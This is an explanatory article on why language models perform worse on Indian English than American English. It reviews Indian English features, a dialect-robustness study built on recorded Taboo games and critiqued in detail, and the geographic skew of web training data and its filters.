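# Why Language Models Handle American English Better than Indian English

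## Indian English, American English and how language models learn English

Indian English is the set of English varieties that people in India speak and write, which have their own grammar, vocabulary and conventions. Standard American English is the edited American variety used in newspapers, textbooks and most tests of computer systems. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn both from very large amounts of text. Researchers who tested the models on both found that the models understand text by American speakers better than text by Indian speakers.

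### English in India

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600, and its traders carried English to ports such as Surat, Bombay, Madras and Calcutta. Public teaching in English began in the 1830s. In 1835 the company replaced Persian with English as its official language, a change supported by the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay. Universities modeled on the University of London opened in Bombay, Madras and Calcutta in 1857 and taught in English, and the colonial civil service hired growing numbers of Indians. After independence in 1947, the government planned to keep English for official business only until 1965, when Hindi would replace it. Protests in Tamil Nadu and other states where few people speak Hindi ended that plan.

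English remains the language of the Supreme Court, most high court business and much of commerce. Buddha Chandrasekhar, who heads a government-backed translation project, complains in *How AI is giving Indians the right to learn their own language* (2026) that higher education, the law and the digital economy depend on a language that nearly 90 percent of Indians do not speak. Companies informally screen candidates for leadership jobs by their English fluency, and Business Today's *Why India Inc is warming up to non English speaking executives* (2026) asks whether they should continue.

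In India's 2011 census, the last to ask about languages, about 129 million people, or 10.6 percent of the population, said they spoke English. Only some 260,000 named it as their first language, while 83 million named it as their second and 46 million as their third. The next census is due in 2027, and a former census commissioner has complained about the long wait (Hindustan Times, *Gap in counting Indians left epistemic void*, 2026). If the 2011 share still holds, India's 1.4 billion people include roughly 150 million English speakers.

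That estimate is uncertain because the answer depends heavily on the question asked. A more recent survey by the Lok Foundation found that 6 percent speak English, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *Educational Language Policy*, a page for civil service candidates. The same page reports that 57.3 percent of 14- to 18-year-olds can read English sentences. ThePrint, an Indian news site, cites an older rural survey in which 46 percent could read a simple English sentence and explain it. Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, a survey of research on dialects and computing, write that India has more English speakers than the United States. The census count does not support that claim, and only a much looser test of what it means to speak English would.

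India's share of AI users is easier to establish. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, reported in February that India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. That was about one in eight of the world total, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market with 100 Million Weekly ChatGPT Users*. By November India had passed the United States to rank first, and OpenAI's managing director for India, Prabhjeet Singh, said the number of Indian users had doubled since January. Singh gave no new total, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) points out that one can't be calculated without the January figure.

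These users do not all write in English. Singh also said that most of India does not use English as its main language and that the company's real focus there is Hindi and the regional languages, as reported on a Chinese technology news site in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026). The 100 million are people in India who use ChatGPT in any language, so the number who type Indian English into it is smaller, by an unknown amount.

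### What sets Indian English apart

The most useful short list of its grammar comes from Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*. They described 22 features, gave an example of each, and counted how often each one turned up in transcripts of Indian speech. Seven of the 22 give the flavor:

| Feature | Indian English | Standard American English | Occurrences |
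|---|---|---|---|
| Missing article | chair is black | the chair is black | 59 in 367 examples |
| Added article | she has a business experience | she has business experience | 25 in 367 examples |
| Progressive with a stative verb | he is having a television | he has a television | 3 in 367 examples |
| Fixed question tag | the children are outside, isn't it? | the children are outside, aren't they? | 786 in about 19,000 utterances |
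| "Is there" at the end | every year inflation is there | every year there is inflation | 302 in about 19,000 utterances |
| Object at the front | minimum one month you have to wait | you have to wait at least one month | 186 in about 19,000 utterances |
| "Only" for emphasis | I was there yesterday only | I was there just yesterday | 95 in about 19,000 utterances |

The larger set of utterances comes from the linguist Claudia Lange, who marked ten features in 100 conversation transcripts. Demszky and colleagues marked the smaller set to cover features that Lange left out.

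People who imitate Indian English use phrases like "I am knowing", which puts a verb that describes a state in the progressive form. This is the best-known feature of Indian English but among the rarest, appearing three times in 367 examples. Missing articles appeared about twenty times as often. Fixed tags appeared roughly once in every 24 of Lange's utterances, and at nearly the same rate in the smaller set. The frequency of object fronting is less certain, since it was about four times as common in the smaller set as in Lange's. The small sample or the use of different people to mark the features could explain this difference.

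All of these counts describe speech. Tags and the emphatic "only" belong mainly to conversation, and an Indian newspaper editor would remove most of them and restore the missing articles. The differences that survive editing are largely in vocabulary and spelling. Indian writers *prepone* a meeting when they move it to an earlier time. A business letter may ask the recipient to *do the needful*, meaning to take whatever steps are required. Newspapers count money in *lakh* (100,000) and *crore* (10 million). Spelling follows British practice, as in *colour* and *centre*, and so do many everyday words, such as *lift* for elevator. Loanwords from Indian languages are also common, especially for food and kinship.

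This vocabulary is large. For *Perceptions of Language Technology Failures from South Asian English Speakers*, Holt, Held and Yang (2024) collected 317 loanwords and 724 other terms from Wiktionary. Their list covers South Asia as a whole, so some of its words may be more common in Pakistan or Bangladesh than in India.

No single person uses all the features in the table. A speaker's English varies with region and with the other languages they know, so linguists distinguish Tamil English, Bengali English, Punjabi English and several more. Hindi, for instance, has no word for "the", so a speaker who grew up with it has to learn where English uses it. Holt and colleagues also list class among the sources of variation within Indian English, and Demszky and colleagues note that how often a person uses dialect features tends to vary with social and economic position. A Supreme Court judgment and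 a voice message between cousins can both be in Indian English and share almost none of these features.

### What linguists mean by a dialect

A dialect is traditionally a regional or local variety of a language. Joshi and colleagues also apply the word to national varieties and the speech of social groups, as do many language model researchers. In this usage, Standard American English is a dialect too. Schools, publishers and dictionaries support it, but it is no more logical or complete than other dialects, and linguists treat all of them as systems with rules.

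Question tags follow different rules in American and Indian English. American English forms the tag from the sentence's verb and subject, as in *aren't they*, *doesn't she* and *can't we*. Indian English can use a single tag for every sentence, much as French uses *n'est-ce pas*. A speaker who says "the children are outside, isn't it?" is following this simpler rule, not misapplying the American one. One rule carries more prestige than the other for social reasons.

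Linguists describe a dialect as a set of features that tend to occur together. The features follow rules, but speakers differ in which ones they use, how often, and in what situations. Many features of Indian English, such as dropping articles or putting objects first, also occur in other dialects of English, and no single feature in the table would prove that a sentence came from India.

The informative measure is therefore the number of times a speaker used a feature divided by the number of times the speaker could have used it. A transcript with no missing articles means little if few of its nouns need one. For this reason, Demszky and colleagues wrote their examples in pairs, with one sentence that has the feature and one that could have had it but does not.

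These features are hard to find automatically. The team could write simple search patterns for only five of the 22. A search for "only" also returns every ordinary use of the word, and a missing article leaves no text to search for. A plain text search therefore cannot measure how much Indian English grammar a large collection of text contains.

Two reference works supply most of the evidence researchers use. One of them, the International Corpus of English (ICE), is a family of matched collections, each with about a million words of speech and writing from one region. Lange's transcripts come from the Indian collection. Because the collections share a design, a researcher can compare Indian and American conversation and be fairly sure that the samples are similar in kind, although the topics will still differ.

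The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE) is an online database of more than two hundred grammatical features, such as the omission of a form of "be" before a noun phrase. For each variety of English, it records a specialist's judgment of how common each feature is, on a scale from pervasive to absent. eWAVE is a convenient checklist for producing text in a dialect by rule. But a judgment such as "pervasive" is less precise than a count, and the atlas leaves out vocabulary, where edited Indian English differs most.

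### How a model learns which English to expect

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand. The tokenizer's makers build this list from the sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so common words usually get their own token and rarer ones are split into several. For example, *postpone* may be a single token while *prepone* is two.

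Training then proceeds in stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and at every point assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program checks the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this probability would be a little higher another time. The quantity it tries to reduce is the average prediction cost:

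cost = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of log p(token given the text before it)

A token with probability 1 costs nothing. The cost climbs steeply as the probability approaches zero.

A simplified example shows why a model gives higher probability to frequent forms. Suppose the training text contains "I was there yesterday" 1,000 times. In 990 cases the sentence stops there, and in 10 it continues with "only". Let q be the probability that the model gives to "only". Its total loss over these cases is −990 log(1 − q) − 10 log q, which is lowest when q = 10/1,000, the frequency in the text. At that value, the loss is about 0.01 for each full stop and about 4.6 for each "only", using natural logarithms. If "only" had followed 300 times out of 1,000, the best q would be 0.3 and the loss for each "only" would be about 1.2. These differences come entirely from the counts, as no one has told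 the model that either form is correct.

Real models are more flexible than this because their predictions depend on all the earlier text. After a paragraph about a flat in Pune that costs 90 lakh, a good model will give higher probability to other Indian usages, including "only". In a short sentence with no such clues, the model falls back on its overall probabilities, which depend on the mix of text in pretraining. Joshi and colleagues describe that mix as either unknown or difficult to determine, so outside researchers have to estimate it from audits of the collections they can inspect.

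A model can assign a phrase a low probability and still interpret it correctly, just as a person from Ohio who has never met the word *prepone* may understand it at once from its form. Researchers therefore have to test whether low probability leads to misinterpretation.

Pretraining produces a system that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using examples of good answers and people's judgments about which of two replies is better. Those judgments reflect people's taste in English as well as their opinion of the content, so the model learns that taste too.

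Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which can be tiny. Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to recognize features of Indian English. Trained on 113 example sentences, about five pairs for each of ten features, it scored 0.848 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on 9,392 labeled utterances from real conversation gave 0.842. The model easily recognized features that depend on a particular word, scoring 0.938 for the emphatic "only", but had more trouble with a missing "be", at 0.746. Recognizing a feature is a much narrower skill than understanding a speaker, so the result does not mean that a hundred sentences would make an assistant fluent in Indian English.

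### The American default in tests

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a model has learned. One of the best known, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of school and professional subjects. OpenAI used it to evaluate GPT-4. Joshi and colleagues note that its questions are in Standard American English, as are most of the benchmarks that developers cite when they claim that a model performs well in English.

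The Bender rule is a convention in the field that authors should name the language they tested instead of leaving readers to assume it was English. Joshi and colleagues want authors to be just as explicit about dialect, because a model that reads Indian English perfectly and a model that cannot follow it at all could get the same score for "English" on a benchmark that contains no Indian English.

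## The word-guessing test that found a gap

To tell those two models apart, a test needs Indian and American speakers to do the same task, each in their own English. For *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024) made such a test from transcripts of a party game. They posted the first version in May 2024 and published the study in a workshop's proceedings in January 2025.

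In the test, three language models had to supply the hidden last word of each dialogue. All three did better on the American dialogues. GPT-4 supplied the right word in 67.8 percent of the American dialogues and 45.6 percent of the Indian ones, a gap of 22 percentage points. When GPT-4 could pick the word from a list, it scored 78.8 and 72.5 percent, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

### The recordings

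Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) recorded pairs of people in India, Nigeria and the United States playing guessing games over video calls with the cameras off. They named the dataset *MD3*, short for Multi-Dialect Dataset of Dialogues. Four of its five authors had also worked on the list of 22 Indian English features.

The word game follows the rules of Taboo. A describer tries to get a guesser to say a word without using the word itself or any of five related words. For "science fiction", the forbidden words were *future*, *imaginary*, *advancements*, *time* and *travel*. Players worked through randomly chosen words in five-minute rounds and could skip any word. MD3 also contains a picture-guessing game, which Srirag and colleagues left out.

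Eisenstein and colleagues chose games because open conversation makes dialects hard to compare. People who chat freely mention local places, which reveal where they live but little about their grammar. In MD3, players in all three countries drew from one pool of words, so the topics are similar even though nobody followed a script. Professional transcribers, nearly all from the same country as the speakers, typed up the recordings.

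A contractor recruited the 27 Indian players in Hyderabad. All of them spoke Telugu as their first language and were highly proficient in English, so they represented only a narrow part of India's population. The 38 American players were native English speakers from the western United States.

The Indian players did use Indian English. In about 62,000 words, they used "having" in the progressive to describe a lasting state 30 times and "only" for emphasis, without excluding anything, 23 times. The Americans never used either word in these ways. The most frequent difference was specific to the game. Indian players said "done" to confirm that they had understood 219 times, and Americans did so once.

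The Indian pairs reported solving 77.5 percent of their word prompts, compared with 83.7 percent for the American pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that some words were harder for players outside the United States because part of the word pool came from lists of popular Wikipedia pages.

### From a game to a test

Srirag and colleagues kept only the games in which the guesser found the word, which left 414 American and 212 Indian dialogues. They replaced the winning guess with a blank and deleted everything after it.

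The word in one Indian game was *fisherman*. The describer asked what there would be in the water, and the guesser answered "Fishes". The describer then asked who would catch that, and the guesser said "Fisherman". The model is given both questions and the first answer, and has to fill in the second. To do so, it has to connect "that" with the fish and identify that the second question asks for a kind of person. An American would probably have asked what lives in the water, but the Indian wording is easy enough to follow.

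The test has two versions. In free prediction, the model can write any word. In selection, it must choose from a list of all the target words in the collection, at most a few hundred. The list helps a great deal when the clue is vague. For example, another pair given the word *fisherman* described a guy catching something in the water, and a model without the list answered "fish".

The main score is accuracy, the share of dialogues in which the model gave exactly the right word. "Angler" would count as wrong for *fisherman*. Srirag and colleagues therefore added a similarity score that gives partial credit. A program called Sentence-BERT turns each word or phrase into a list of numbers, and phrases with related meanings get similar lists. With *a* as the list for the right answer and *b* as the list for the model's answer, the score is

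similarity = 100 × (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

An identical answer scores 100, and most wrong answers score well above zero.

The three models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Llama 3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. All three are now old, so the results describe the models of early 2024. OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, *Deprecations*, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 Turbo Preview, the version of GPT-4 in the study.

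Srirag and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on dialogues they kept out of the test. OpenAI did not allow them to fine-tune GPT-4.

### The size of the gap

The table gives accuracy in percent on the 311 American and 160 Indian test dialogues. The gaps are simple subtractions of the scores.

| Model | Free: American | Free: Indian | Gap | Selection: American | Selection: Indian | Gap |
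|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 45.6 | 22.2 | 78.8 | 72.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 34.4 | 18.3 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 59.1 | 40.0 | 19.1 | 71.3 | 60.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 | 60.5 | 43.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 65.3 | 54.4 | 10.9 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 0.2 |

The American score is higher in all ten comparisons. In their conclusion, Srirag and colleagues report an average advantage of 12.66 points of similarity and 17.4 points of accuracy "across all configurations", but those figures average only the five free-prediction gaps. The five selection gaps average 6.3 points of similarity and 6.2 of accuracy. The average accuracy gap over all ten comparisons is about 12 points, so 17.4 overstates it by almost half.

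The published table also contains some errors. For GPT-3.5 in selection, Srirag and colleagues print accuracy gaps of 21.0 points before fine-tuning and 16.2 after, but the scores in the same columns differ by only 3.3 and 10.7. The scores are probably right, because they agree with the gains from fine-tuning printed beside them. One score still looks odd, because GPT-3.5 apparently did worse on American dialogues with the list (50.8) than without it (52.7), while the researchers mention only one case in which the list failed to help, on a different set of dialogues. If the printed gaps were correct, the selection average would rise to about 11 points, well short of 17.4.

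A further problem is that the test is small. The standard error of the gap between two percentages is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For GPT-4 in free prediction, p₁ is 0.678 with 311 dialogues and p₂ is 0.456 with 160. The standard error is 4.7 points and the 95 percent margin is about twice that, so the gap is 22 points, plus or minus 9. In selection, the same calculation gives a gap of 6.3 points, plus or minus 8, which is compatible with no gap.

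All five free-prediction gaps are larger than their margins, though the gap for fine-tuned Llama 3 is only slightly larger. In selection, two of the five gaps are slightly larger than their margins. They are 10.7 plus or minus 9.1 for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 10.6 plus or minus 9.3 for Llama 3 before fine-tuning.

Even these margins are too narrow, because the formula treats the dialogues as independent. The 160 Indian test dialogues come from at most 27 people, and one person with an unusual way of giving clues could affect many of them. The agreement among the three models does not solve this, because they were all tested on the same dialogues. The free-prediction gap would still be clear with considerably wider margins, but the selection gap would not.

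It is hard to decide which version of the test better reflects everyday use. Free prediction is closer in one respect, because people who type a question into an assistant do not include a list of possible answers. But they can use the most helpful words, which Taboo forbids.

### Fine-tuning on a few dozen dialogues

Llama 3 improved more on Indian dialogues than on American ones when Srirag and colleagues fine-tuned it. The gap between its scores on the two fell from 10.6 points to 0.2 on selection and from 16.7 to 10.9 on free prediction. The Indian training set had only 52 dialogues.

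After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's free-prediction gap rose slightly, from 18.3 to 19.1, and its selection gap grew from 3.3 to 10.7. Only Llama 3 became more equitable, although Srirag and colleagues write in their abstract that the smaller models "work more equitably after fine-tuning".

The near-tie in selection doesn't show how a single model would treat both groups, because Srirag and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 for each set of dialogues. The copy trained on 103 American dialogues scored 74.6 percent, and the copy trained on 52 Indian ones scored 74.4 percent. With so few speakers in the collection, the training and test dialogues probably share players, so a model could have picked up the habits of particular people or simply the format of the game. The 7.1-point improvement in selection on American dialogues suggests that learning the game helped to some extent.

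### What happens when the dialect changes and the game stays the same

The Indian and American dialogues differ in more than dialect, so Srirag and colleagues made two artificial sets to isolate its effect. They added Indian English features to the American dialogues with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies listed grammar rules, and told GPT-4 to remove "exaggerations and dialectal information" from the Indian ones. If wording causes the gap, scores should fall on the altered American dialogues and rise on the altered Indian ones.

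Both happened, by very different amounts. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the models without fine-tuning.

| Model | Indian grammar added, free | Indian grammar added, selection | Dialect removed, free | Dialect removed, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −7.8 | −4.4 | +0.2 | +4.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −12.7 | −19.2 | +5.3 | +9.8 |
| Llama 3 | −6.5 | −8.7 | +2.0 | +3.4 |

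For GPT-4 in free prediction, adding Indian grammar reproduces about a third of the 22-point gap, and removing the dialect closes almost none of it. This suggests that most of the gap comes from something a rewrite doesn't change, such as the clues the players chose. In selection, adding the grammar lowers the score by 4.4 points and removing the dialect raises it by 4.6, each about 70 percent of the 6.3-point gap. If so, dialect lowers GPT-4's score by roughly 4 to 8 points in either version of the test, and free prediction adds a second, larger difficulty.

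This is the most informative experiment in the study, but it is weak evidence, partly because the two sets contain different dialogues. Multi-VALUE failed on some of the American games, leaving 332 of 414. The average number of words per game fell from 42.1 to 35.2, while the average number of speaking turns rose from 4.1 to 4.9. Grammar rules do not add turns, so the dropped games must have had fewer and longer turns than the rest. Dropping them may account for part of the 7.8-point loss.

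GPT-4 caused a similar loss on the Indian side, leaving 171 of 212 dialogues. It sometimes summarized a game instead of rewriting it. In one case it turned a halting exchange about a muscular film character into a paragraph that ended by naming Captain America. Srirag and colleagues removed such cases. Even in the rewrites they kept, GPT-4 could add information that the speaker had not given. Its version of the *fisherman* game includes a question about "the creatures in the water", although the Indian player never mentioned creatures. GPT-4 also had access to the answer while it rewrote the clues.

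The rule-based dialogues have the opposite fault, as some are hard for anyone to read. One clue for *podium* describes a preacher who "are churching", which no Indian speaker is likely to say. A model that fails on such a sentence may have no trouble with real Indian English, so the losses in the first two columns probably exaggerate the effect of Indian grammar.

The margins of error are wide here too. If the two sets in each comparison are treated as separate samples, the margin is 8 points for the 7.8-point loss, about 11 for the 0.2-point gain, and 10 for the 4.6-point gain. The real margins are smaller because many of the same games appear in both sets, but calculating them requires the results for each dialogue.

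### The mistakes the models made

From each set, Srirag and colleagues drew 30 dialogues that the models had got wrong, and one author sorted the mistakes into six types. A dialogue could fall under more than one type. The counts below are for free prediction before fine-tuning.

| Error type | What went wrong | GPT-4, American | GPT-4, Indian | Llama 3, American | Llama 3, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
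| Ambiguous description | The clue fits several words | 18 | 13 | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong description | The guesser succeeded on an unfinished or misleading clue | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Broken-down description | The describer explained the answer in pieces | 3 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared cultural context | The clue relies on something both players know | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Public figure | The model failed to identify a famous person | 6 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
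| Fallback | The clue was good and no other type fits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ambiguous descriptions are a common problem in the game. One describer asked for something found in the front part of cars, and the guesser correctly answered *engine*, but a model could reasonably have written several other words. A good answer can also count as wrong. When a describer spoke of standing on the corner without money, a model answered "panhandle", but the target was *beg*.

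In games with wrong descriptions, the players won even though the clue was inaccurate. In one, the target was *Atlantic Ocean*, but the describer's clue referred to the bottom of India. The model answered "Kanyakumari", the town at the country's southern tip. That fits the clue better than the Atlantic does, and it required some knowledge of Indian geography.

Descriptions that break the target into parts show the clearest difference between the two groups, at least for GPT-4. Players who had to convey *Billie Holiday* explained "Billie" and "Holiday" separately. In the game for *Russian language*, the players first got to Russia, then added an N, then reached the language. GPT-4 made mistakes tied to such descriptions on 16 of the Indian dialogues and 3 of the American ones. When it had the list to choose from, it made 5 on the Indian dialogues.

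The similarity scores do not indicate that many of these errors were near misses, such as "Russian" for *Russian language*, where the model has followed the conversation fairly well. On a scale where a correct answer scores 100, GPT-4's wrong answers averaged about 30 for the American dialogues and 32 for the Indian ones. If half of the Indian errors had been near misses, the second average would have been much higher. Llama 3 made only two errors of this type on Indian dialogues, so the difficulty may also be particular to GPT-4, or to the way one person sorted the mistakes.

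Shared cultural context is the type most relevant to whether the models lack knowledge of India. In one game the answer was the singer Adele. The describer, who was Indian, talked about breakfast foods to lead the guesser to *idli*, a steamed rice cake from South India, and then asked for a name that sounds like it. In another, the answer was *Ryan Reynolds*. The describer asked for a pen that the two of them had used at school. The guesser tried a brand called Cello and then Reynolds, and the pair moved on to the actor's first name. A model answered with another pen, the Flair Fine Grip. Its answer fit the subject of pens but missed the shift from the pen to the person, even though "Reynolds" was already in the dialogue.

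Americans also rely on shared culture. One describer called Mark Wahlberg the original member of the Funky Bunch, who later gave up music, and a model answered "Marky", half of his stage name. GPT-4 made six such errors on American dialogues and five on Indian ones, while Llama 3 made four and five, respectively. The errors on Indian dialogues represent a larger share of all games because the models failed more often on those dialogues overall. Even so, with counts this small, there is no sign that cultural references account for most of the gap.

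Srirag and colleagues, who treat dialect as a stand-in for culture, argue that the list of options does not help with this type of error. Llama 3's results fit that claim, as its errors on Indian dialogues only fell from five to four. But GPT-4's fell from five to two, about the same rate as its errors overall.

Errors about public figures were more common in the American dialogues. One American-style clue for Mike Tyson described a big guy who punched people and had a lisp, and the model answered Darth Vader. Fallback errors appeared only in the dialogues that Multi-VALUE had rewritten, including the one with the churching preacher, and this is one more reason to distrust that set.

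### Other differences between the Indian and American games

The target words lean toward Western culture. Srirag and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the players must have known the words well enough, because the study kept only games in which the Indian guesser found the word. That filter removes words the players failed to convey, but not words they conveyed in a roundabout way. The route through *idli* to Adele is what one would expect from someone with little to say about Adele, whereas an American who knows her songs can describe her directly. A model could therefore do worse on the Indian game without having any trouble with Indian English.

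Comparing only words that both groups had played would deal with part of this problem. The shared pool makes this possible, but Srirag and colleagues do not report such a comparison. In their data, answers with more than one word, such as *Justin Bieber*, made up 26 percent of the American games and 28 percent of the Indian ones, so the share of long answers does not explain the gap.

The Indian dialogues are also longer, averaging 6.8 turns and 57 words, against 4.1 turns and 42 words for the American ones. Srirag and colleagues attribute this to the Americans' greater familiarity with the words. They observe that the models did best on the set with the fewest turns and worst on the set with the most. The two sets in between also fit this pattern. In free prediction, GPT-4 scored 67.8 percent on the American dialogues (4.1 turns), 60.0 on the American dialogues with added Indian grammar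 (4.9), 45.8 on the Indian dialogues without dialect (6.3) and 45.6 on the originals (6.8). The scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 fall in the same order. Length therefore predicts these scores as well as dialect does. Four averages can't separate the two explanations, but a comparison of Indian and American games of equal length could.

Srirag and colleagues also did not test how well people could fill in the blanks from the transcripts. A human guesser solved every game, but that person could hear the describer's voice and often had similar experiences of things like school and breakfast to draw on. Readers in Ohio might miss as many words in the Hyderabad games as GPT-4 did, and readers in Hyderabad might struggle with American references such as the Funky Bunch. Without human scores to compare, we can't tell how much of the 22-point gap comes from the model's weaknesses and how much from the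 difficulty of the transcripts.

Finally, Srirag and colleagues treat Indian English as a single dialect, which they list as a limitation and call an unrealistic generalization. The recordings are much more uniform than that label suggests, because all the Indian speakers had Telugu as a first language and came through one recruiter in one city. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that many of the features in the recordings depend on the speaker's first language and may not carry over to other Indians. The result applies most securely to the spoken English of Telugu speakers in Hyderabad. Other tests are needed to show how far it extends to a Punjabi speaker in Delhi, or to anyone who types a question and has time to edit it.

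## The training-data explanation: models see more American English

The simplest explanation for the gap in the word-guessing test is that language models are trained on far more American English than Indian English. Few of the web pages collected for training come from India, and filters discard a slightly larger share of Asian pages than of American ones. The remaining text uses American spellings and words about three times as often as British ones, many of which Indian writers share. Models give the rarer forms lower probability. Researchers have measured each of these steps, but they have not shown that lower probability makes a model worse at understanding Indian speakers.

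### Where the text comes from

Much of the English in training data comes from Common Crawl, a San Francisco nonprofit that archives web pages and shares them for free. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) reports that the archive holds about 250 billion pages, grows by 3 to 5 billion each month, and is not a representative sample of the web.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a collection of 365 million English pages that Google researchers had filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They drew 175,000 pages at random and looked up the country of the server behind each one. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of them. India, which they rank second in the world by number of English speakers, had 3.4 pages for every 100 American ones, or about 1.7 percent of the sample. The Philippines had 0.1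 pages for every 100 American ones, Pakistan 0.06 and Nigeria 0.03.

If the United States has roughly 300 million English speakers, the 129 million in India's census amount to 43 for every 100 American speakers. That is about twelve times the ratio of Indian to American pages. Even by the lower survey estimate, in which 6 percent of Indians speak English, India has only about one-eighth as many pages as its number of speakers would suggest.

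Server location is a poor guide to where a writer lives, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. A company in Pune may rent space in a data center in Virginia. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to label 30.9 billion web documents by region using clues in their web addresses, such as a country ending. They could label only 25.6 percent. Where the address gave the strongest evidence of a region, that region matched the server's country 22 percent of the time. They also caution that a region label is not the author's location.

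Website owners' descriptions of themselves give a better estimate. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gathered the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language sites from Common Crawl and labeled 6.5 million of the sites with the country that the page mentioned most. About 91 percent of the labels were right. The United States had 3 million sites, the United Kingdom 803,000 and India 335,000.

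By this count India has 11 sites for every 100 American ones, more than three times the ratio based on servers. That is still only about a quarter of the ratio of Indian to American English speakers in the census counts. Britain has more than twice as many sites as India, though its population is only about half the number of English speakers in India.

The share of text that contains Indian grammar must be lower than India's 5 percent of sites, because about three quarters of the sites in the collection belong to organizations, whose pages are mostly edited prose. The home page of a Chennai accounting firm, for example, is unlikely to contain a fixed question tag or an emphatic "only".

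Developers in India use the same sources. PARAM-1, a model built for Indian users, has 5 trillion tokens of training text. According to *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), its 3.48 trillion English tokens come from general collections such as FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and filtered Common Crawl. The text its developers gathered specially for India is in Hindi. A model built for India can therefore still learn its English mostly from American pages.

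### What the filters take out

Developers discard most of the text they collect. The English part of the April 2019 snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens, of which 156 billion, or 11 percent, went into C4. Filters removed lines without final punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing any word from a list of banned terms. They also removed pages that a program called langdetect rated less than 99 percent likely to be in English.

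Rules like these can remove more of one dialect than another without anyone intending it. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on American tweets. The banned-word list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The model has no category for Indian English, so the estimate cannot show how many Indian English pages the list removed.

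Lucy and colleagues come closer to an answer. They ran ten filters that developers have used on one random page from each site in their collection. Four of the filters identify English, five score a page's "quality" by its resemblance to a reference such as Wikipedia, and the last is a set of simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model. One Gopher rule requires at least two words from a list of eight common ones, including *the*, *of* and *and*, so a page that leaves out some articles would still pass it.

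The Gopher rules removed 30 percent of pages from Southern Asia and 26 percent from Northern America. India has no published rate, but it accounts for four fifths of the Southern Asian sites, so the regional rate is a reasonable substitute. Applied to the site counts, these rates would reduce the number of Indian sites per 100 American sites from 11.2 to 10.6. The shortage of Indian pages at collection is many times larger than this reduction.

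Asian pages fare worse on the language filters than on the quality filters. After controlling for topic, page length and type of owner, Lucy and colleagues estimated that Asian pages score 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations below American ones on the four English detectors. Of the five quality filters, three score Asian pages slightly higher than comparable American ones and one scores them slightly lower. The fifth, which discards pages that a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts poorly, scores them 0.15 standard deviations lower. These figures are for Asia as a whole, and only about a third of the Asian sites are Indian.

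Lucy and colleagues read the paragraphs that the detectors had marked as not English and found two causes. Some paragraphs were in English but full of names of people, products or places outside the English-speaking world, and others mixed languages. Both are common on Indian websites. A wedding caterer's page with Hindi dish names and a sentence or two of Hindi among the English could easily fall short of C4's 99 percent threshold.

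The study probably understates the loss, because it included only pages that one detector had already scored as more likely English than not. Developers also apply several filters in a row, whereas Lucy and colleagues tested each one separately. Even so, a loss of a few points at each step would be far smaller than the shortage that already existed when the pages were collected.

### Counting American and British forms

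Page counts show where text comes from, but not what kind of English it contains. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) measures this by counting words, using 1,813 matched pairs of American and British terms. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling, like *color* and *colour*, and 275 differ in vocabulary, like *elevator* and *lift*. The paper tracks the pairs through training data, tokenizers, model probabilities and model output.

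They calculated the American share of each pair in six pretraining collections and averaged the shares, so that a rare pair counts as much as a common one. They also scored 10,000 documents from each collection on a broader measure that covers grammar and phrasing as well as single words. The table gives the American share in percent.

| Collection | Kind of text | Spelling | Vocabulary | Broad measure |
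|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Unpublished novels | 86.8 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia | 72.9 | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| C4 | Web pages | 75.1 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | Web pages | 77.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| RedPajama (sample) | Mixed | 76.0 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| Dolma (sample) | Mixed | 77.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |

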